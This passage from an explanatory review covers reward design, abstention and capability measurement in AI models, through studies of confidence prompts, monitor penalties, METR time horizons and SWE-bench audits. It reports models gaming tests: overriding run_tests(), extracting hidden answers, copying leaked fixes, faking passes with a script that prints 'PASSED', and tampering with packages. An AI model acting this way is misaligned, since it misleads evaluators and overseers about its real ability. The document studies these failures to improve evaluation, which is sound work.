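| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Think | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91% | −0.85 | −0.17 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it. Acting on it isn't enough, because even with the threshold rule all ten models scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question. GPT-4.1-mini's calibration figures imply that it was right about 7% of the time with a stated confidence of 91%. A rule that relies on such stated confidence will still let many wrong answers through. All ten models date from 2025, so newer ones may respond differently.

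Models do react to some stated payoffs. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asked models for a confidence level, told them the payoffs and gave them five principles about honesty and evidence. When a model abstained, the study asked for its best guess anyway, to check whether the withheld answer was correct. With payoffs of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions about little-known facts, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Without the payoffs, it answered 76%, and 43% of those answers were wrong.

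Zong and colleagues multiplied each payoff by 100 in turn, and the reward for abstaining accounted for most of the effect. The threshold column below comes from comparing the expected payoff of answering with the payoff for abstaining.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Errors held back | Correct answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | −1 | 0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
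| 1 | −100 | 0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 | −1 | 40 | Never | 78% | 68% |

A hundredfold penalty changed almost nothing, as Wang and colleagues also found. A hundredfold reward for abstaining had a large effect, but far less than it should have, because no answer could earn as much as the 40 points it offered. The model seems to respond to how attractive abstaining is in general, without calculating a threshold.

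The theory of training applies only partly to prompts. In training, a reward for abstaining can replace a penalty for errors, but in a prompt the choice between them matters a great deal. Multiplying the payoffs for correct answers, errors and abstentions by the same number had little effect, as the theory predicts, but a model that ignored the numbers would behave the same way.

Telling a model in words to abstain when uncertain can also make it abstain too often. When Zong and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions. Their full prompt avoided this, and they report that it distinguished errors from correct answers 28.7% better on average than withholding the answers with the lowest stated confidence. Most of that average improvement comes from Llama. On GPT-5 mini, withholding low-confidence answers worked slightly better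 than the prompt.

### Punishing a cheat or discarding it

A penalty can also depend on a monitor that looks for cheating. In one benchmark, the small model Qwen3-4B writes code to solve programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checks it. The loophole is that the model's code can replace this function by defining its own run_tests(). Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its responses. When trained with no countermeasure, it discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. By the end of training, 79% of its responses to test problems passed only the run_tests() they had defined themselves. Another 14% solved the problem correctly but still replaced run_tests().

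Experiments on the benchmark compared two ways to use a monitor during training. One subtracted a penalty from the reward of each flagged response, and the other removed flagged responses from the update. Each version had three runs. With a perfect monitor, cheating stayed at about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with removal, and both models solved more problems than one trained with no loophole. Across all the monitors, including less accurate ones, cheating rose above 20% in four removal runs and one penalty run.

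Removal is weaker because it discards the cheats that the monitor catches but leaves the ones it misses with their full reward, and nothing in the update discourages cheating. If the monitor flags a large share of the responses, the few cheats it misses also make up more of what remains. Even with a perfect monitor, responses that solved the problem and also replaced the check stayed in the training data. These responses became more common and seem to have kept the model replacing the check.

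The one penalty run that failed badly used a monitor with 10% of its labels deliberately reversed. A response that passed earned 3.5 points, of which 0.5 was for its format, and the penalty was 3. A cheat that the monitor caught therefore earned 0.5, the same as an unflagged honest failure. With one cheat in ten escaping, the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

Cheating still earned more reward than failing honestly. A penalty of slightly more than 3.33 points would have reversed this. The designers didn't try one, so the run is consistent with the lower limit on penalties but doesn't test it.

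Missed cheats and false alarms had different effects, much as the theory suggests. A language model used as a judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheats, and a penalty based on its verdicts still gave good protection. It also flagged many programs that did not cheat, and the trained model learned less about programming as a result. When monitors were equally accurate, removal harmed programming skill slightly less than the penalty did, so the better choice may not be obvious for a developer whose monitor raises many false alarms.

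Some monitors also became less accurate during training. In runs where cheating took hold, accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the first and last ten steps. In one such run, the model's responses grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at assessing long responses. This seems to fit the prediction that training would search for fakes the monitor misses, but there were too few such runs to be sure.

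### Training the auditor as well

Agarwal and colleagues tested their solver and auditor on programming problems. The solver, a 7-billion-parameter model, either wrote a program or abstained. If it wrote one, the auditor could write a test that it predicted the program would fail. Real tests were then used to determine whether the program was correct.

A separate controller chose the rewards for both models from eight preset options. After each block of training, it measured the pair's performance on other problems and used the result to choose the next option. It scored a correct program at 1, an error the auditor caught at 0.5, an abstention at 0.1, a false alarm at −0.3 and an uncaught error at −1.

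On problems the models hadn't trained on, wrong programs fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all responses. With fixed rewards for the pair, the share ended at 59.8% or 60.8%, depending on the rewards, and it was 62.2% when the solver trained alone. The headline reduction of 52% is from 59.8%, the best of these baselines, to 28.6%.

On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs was 56.75% with the controller and 84% with fixed rewards for correctness, a reduction of 32%. But the solver trained with the controller also abstained far more often and solved fewer problems overall. By the researchers' own values, it did worse than both the solver trained with fixed rewards and the original model.

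The solver trained with the controller learned to abstain more, but it still attempted far too many problems. Its attempts were more reliable than those of the other solvers, though most were still wrong. On LiveCodeBench, 84% of the fixed-reward solver's responses were wrong programs, so it solved at most 16% of the problems. The controller-trained solver solved fewer, so more than 78% of its attempts must have been wrong.

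These results don't test the prediction that a harsher penalty makes the auditor check less and leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged. To test it, Agarwal and colleagues would have had to vary only the solver's penalty and measure how often the auditor intervened, but they varied whole sets of rewards. It is also unclear why the controller helped. The default set of rewards was among the best by the controller's final estimates, yet training with that set throughout achieved almost nothing. Changing the rewards over time may matter more than which set is in use, but each version had only one run, so the difference could be due to chance.

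### Stronger and weaker models under one penalty

The theory's central claim about penalties is that they reduce a weak policy's expected reward more than a strong one's. Testing this would require training two models of different ability against a verifier that accepts some fakes, and varying the penalty. None of these experiments did that, and none raised the penalty to the upper limit the theory predicts, where false alarms make correct answers not worth giving.

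The closest study is by He and colleagues, who trained models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters in the same ways, though their answer keys make it hard for fake answers to pass. For a target p, a correct answer scores 1 − p, a wrong one −p and an abstention 0. The scores below are averaged over targets from 0 to 90% and over all the test questions.

| Training | Smaller model's score | Larger model's score | Gap in score | Gap in accuracy when forced to answer |
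|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.167 | 0.195 | 0.028 | 5.8 points |
| Stated confidence (RLCR) | 0.235 | 0.236 | 0.001 | 6.9 points |
| Explicit targets (RLEC) | 0.214 | 0.261 | 0.047 | 6.7 points |

The larger model was more accurate by a similar margin in every case, but the gap in score depended heavily on the training and was widest with explicit targets. With stated confidence, the two models scored almost the same overall, even though the reward used, RLCR, never rewards a model for failing on purpose. The larger model did better on science questions but lost that advantage by being confidently wrong about obscure facts. It scored −0.311 on SimpleQA-Verified, while the smaller model scored −0.094.

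## Apparent and real capability in deployed and frontier systems

Outside controlled experiments, testers often have only a flawed measure and a log of what the system did, so they must decide how to score successes that look like cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model from OpenAI, the main result varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on how such successes were scored.

### Three time horizons for one model

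METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, summarises a model's ability by its *50% time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times paid experts on most of the tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve relating success to task length. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them much faster.

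When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic tools. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

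METR normally scores such attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, and scoring them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

An invented example shows how the figures can spread so far. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, with four honest successes, two honest failures and four cheats. A simple curve for the chance of success on a task of length t is

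1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ),

where H is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 0.6, the three ways of scoring the cheats give these results:

| How cheating counts | Success rate in the example | Horizon in the example | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 40% | 8 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 67% | 51 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
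| As success | 80% | 161 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Doubling the success rate from 40% to 80% multiplies the horizon by 20, because the curve is so shallow that raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way.

Each way of scoring assumes something about what the model would have done if it couldn't cheat. Scoring cheating attempts as failures assumes it would always have failed, and scoring them as successes assumes it would always have succeeded. Discarding them assumes it would have succeeded as often as in its other attempts, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it finds hard. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which made the interval very wide.

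METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Its tests also provide little evidence about very long tasks, since only five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, as The Decoder reports. METR still believes the model is not far beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend. The 11.3-hour figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and below Claude Mythos Preview, which reached at least 16 hours. But the interval around 11.3 hours is too wide to rank the three models with confidence.

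How often a model cheats may also depend on the test's prompts and instructions, so the same model could cheat less in another set-up. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Remembered answers and rejected solutions

A benchmark can mismeasure a model's capability even if the model follows every rule. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that developers reported and fixed in open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two faults in the benchmark, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

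Some tests reject correct work, so scores can understate a model's capability. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One test imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Another problem describes one bug, but its tests cover three. The faulty problems make up 82 of the benchmark's 500, or about 16%, and there may be more among those OpenAI didn't audit.

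Models have also seen some of the problems and fixes in training, so they can raise their scores through recall. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three sometimes reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID number. This shows that the models memorized some answers, but controlled experiments better measure how much recall raises a score.

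The two faults can combine. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the release in which the developers had added it. A test that requires an unstated name therefore favours a model that has memorised the original fix over an equally skilled model that hasn't.

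OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a separate review by engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Many of the faults make correct work fail, but some tests check too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers named inadequate tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

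The best models were already passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only about 66% were sound, so a model with that score must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least 14% of the benchmark. It might have passed those by satisfying a weak test, guessing an unstated requirement or finding the original fix.

### Could the model have written the fix it copied?

The original fix is often easy to find because it is in the project's later history or on the public web. The coding company Cursor built an agent to check the logs of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting for retrieved fixes. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the agent found the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to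 the software website Hyrax (2026).

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much skill the copying concealed. The model copied on about 55% of all tasks (63% of 87.1%) and solved another 32% itself. If it could still solve that 32% after Cursor closed off the answers, the other 41% it solved must have been tasks on which it had previously copied. So it could do about three-quarters of the copied tasks without copying. Cursor sells a competing coding model, but it reports a similar drop for that model too.

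In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a frontier model copied solutions word for word from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of them, so it had the skill for about two-thirds of the tasks but failed the other 114. Luck probably explains little of this drop, though it may account for a few of the failures, since models don't succeed on every attempt. In a separate test that the paper cites, blocking leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 of its failures into passes.

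The public test environments for SWE-bench Pro included later versions of the code, so an agent could come across the fix while reading a project's history for ordinary reasons. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing these versions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58% and GPT-5.4's by 3.32 points. When the researchers told two Qwen models to inspect the history, the leak raised their scores by much more, about 17 and 21 points over a clean environment. A leak can therefore bring a weaker model's score closer to a stronger one's if the weaker model uses it more.

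A model can learn to use a leak during training without being told to. One of the developer Poolside's models gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend of reinforcement learning, reaching about 64%. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* reports that other benchmarks showed no such jump and that the company traced the gain to an exploit. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes similar leaks in many training environments. In one environment, 11 of the 19 full rewards came from material the model fetched from the internet.

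Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and cut agents off from the internet. They also moved grading to a fresh copy of each environment. Under the original grading, a program could get full marks by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED", without touching the project's code.

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the 11 systems tested, scores 87.2%. High scores on the old benchmark therefore didn't come only from cheating, and its faulty tests had also hidden real skill. The systems differ much more on 51 especially hard tasks, where Opus 5 scores 98.0% and Haiku 5.5 scores 52.9%. The new benchmark may slightly favour Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 because the researchers found some of the faulty tasks by examining those two models' failures, but only 39 of the 200 tasks flagged in that round came from this method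 alone.

### Finished papers that experts rejected

Hidden tests can't determine whether research is good, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The researchers who had written those papers and submitted them to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS then graded the agents' work. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, and extra money for computing.

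They did all the engineering, including surveying earlier research, repairing faulty computing setups, running hundreds of experiments and producing complete papers. But the original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The original researchers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and much like their own. But the agents abandoned those ideas after only small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent was asked to find a way to detect when a model's input data had changed. It tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

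Kirgis and colleagues checked the logs and code and found no significant attempt by the agents to hide or misrepresent results. The agents began with attractive claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. But they had to submit a paper, which Kirgis and colleagues think may have pushed one agent towards writing up a negative result. An honest system that can't decline a task may still submit work that has all the outward features of good research.

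One of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the experts later raised. But it may not have been a good judge, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well.

The experts had spent months on the same questions, so they could tell which faults mattered. But they knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The study covers only two papers, and some of its core team disclose that they are publicly sceptical of claims that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the same problems appeared.

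The rejections don't prove that the agents lacked the necessary skill. Both main runs left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and earlier trials with less reasoning had produced worse papers. A better set-up might therefore get better results from the same model, although Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time alone would help.

### Charging four points for an error

Many companies use AI products that search a set of documents before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compares three of these products. All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products. They asked each product 1,000 factual questions three times. A correct answer scored 1, an abstention 0 and an error −4, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 80%.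 The products had no information about the penalty, so the scores reflect how they normally behave.

| System | Accuracy | Abstained | Accuracy when answering | Score with −4 per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 0.862 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | −1.933 |

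Gemini ranks first by plain accuracy, and OpenAI ranks first when each error subtracts 4 points. The authors' own product ranks third under both scoring rules. OpenAI's lead over Gemini narrowly misses statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0084, against a threshold of 0.0083). GPT-5.4 without documents scored far below the 0 it would have earned by declining every question.

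Much of OpenAI's lead comes from 18 questions. The researchers had collected one document for each question, but for these 18 it did not contain the answer. They counted any answer to them as an error, even if it was right. Gemini answered in 53 of 54 trials and was right in 33 of them. Changing those 33 scores from 1 to −4 lowered its average by 0.055.

Without this rule, OpenAI would score about 0.872, Gemini 0.848 and CustomGPT.ai 0.777. The order would stay the same, but OpenAI's lead would shrink from 0.069 to about 0.024. The rule matters more when the penalty for an error is 9 points. CustomGPT.ai then beats Gemini by 0.645 to 0.588, but without the rule Gemini would stay ahead, at about 0.70 to 0.67.

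Whether the rule is fair depends on what the product is for. A law firm that wants answers drawn from its own contracts has reason to worry about a product that answers from memory, which will often be wrong about private documents. Someone who just wants the right answer has less reason to mind. The danger to the law firm is a plausible guess, since Do Rosario and colleagues didn't test private documents.

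The test conditions also differed between products. OpenAI's and Gemini's had instructions to decline when the documents didn't contain the answer, while CustomGPT.ai's did not, which makes its caution more striking. The Gemini product ran on a Google Flash model because access to the Pro version was limited. The researchers published their logs so others can check the scores.

### Which cheats come to light

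A log can show that a model cheated without showing whether it could have done the task honestly. A 2025 post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, listed this as an open question. The post notes that many cheats came after the model had tried and failed to do the task normally. This suggests the model lacked the skill, but a model that cheats after one failure might have succeeded on a second honest try.

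Blocking the cheat and rerunning the task gives better evidence, as it did for the copied fixes. But testers can block only the loopholes they know about, and a model may spend the new attempt looking for another. When Dan and colleagues blocked network access, some agents that could no longer download a fix tampered with the software packages their code relied on. If a model fails after spending its attempt this way, that doesn't prove it couldn't have solved the task.

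Published cases are also a skewed sample. In 2025 most of them involved programming, perhaps because developers trained models heavily on it or because people looked there most. The 2025 post also found fewer reports about Google's models than about OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but left open whether Google's models cheated less or had been tested less.

Conspicuous cheats are also easier to find. Poolside became suspicious because the score jumped over a weekend. If the same exploit had spread slowly, the company might have mistaken the gain for progress. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, missed a cheat by its own code-optimising system, which reused memory that already held the correct answer. Outside researchers found the cheat after the release.

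Suppose two models each fake 100 of 1,000 tasks. Reviewers catch 90 of the first model's clumsy fakes but only 30 of the second model's subtle ones. The second model appears to cheat a third as often and gets credit for 70 undetected fakes, compared with 10 for the first. Its score would therefore overstate what it can do even if every detected fake counted as a failure. METR's figure of 11.3 hours could be too high for the same reason.

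A fall in detected cheating would also be hard to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR says it might worry more if later models showed much less of this behaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection. Auditing a random sample of successes, including those no monitor flagged, would give a less biased estimate of the cheating rate, but it would still miss any fake the auditors couldn't recognise.
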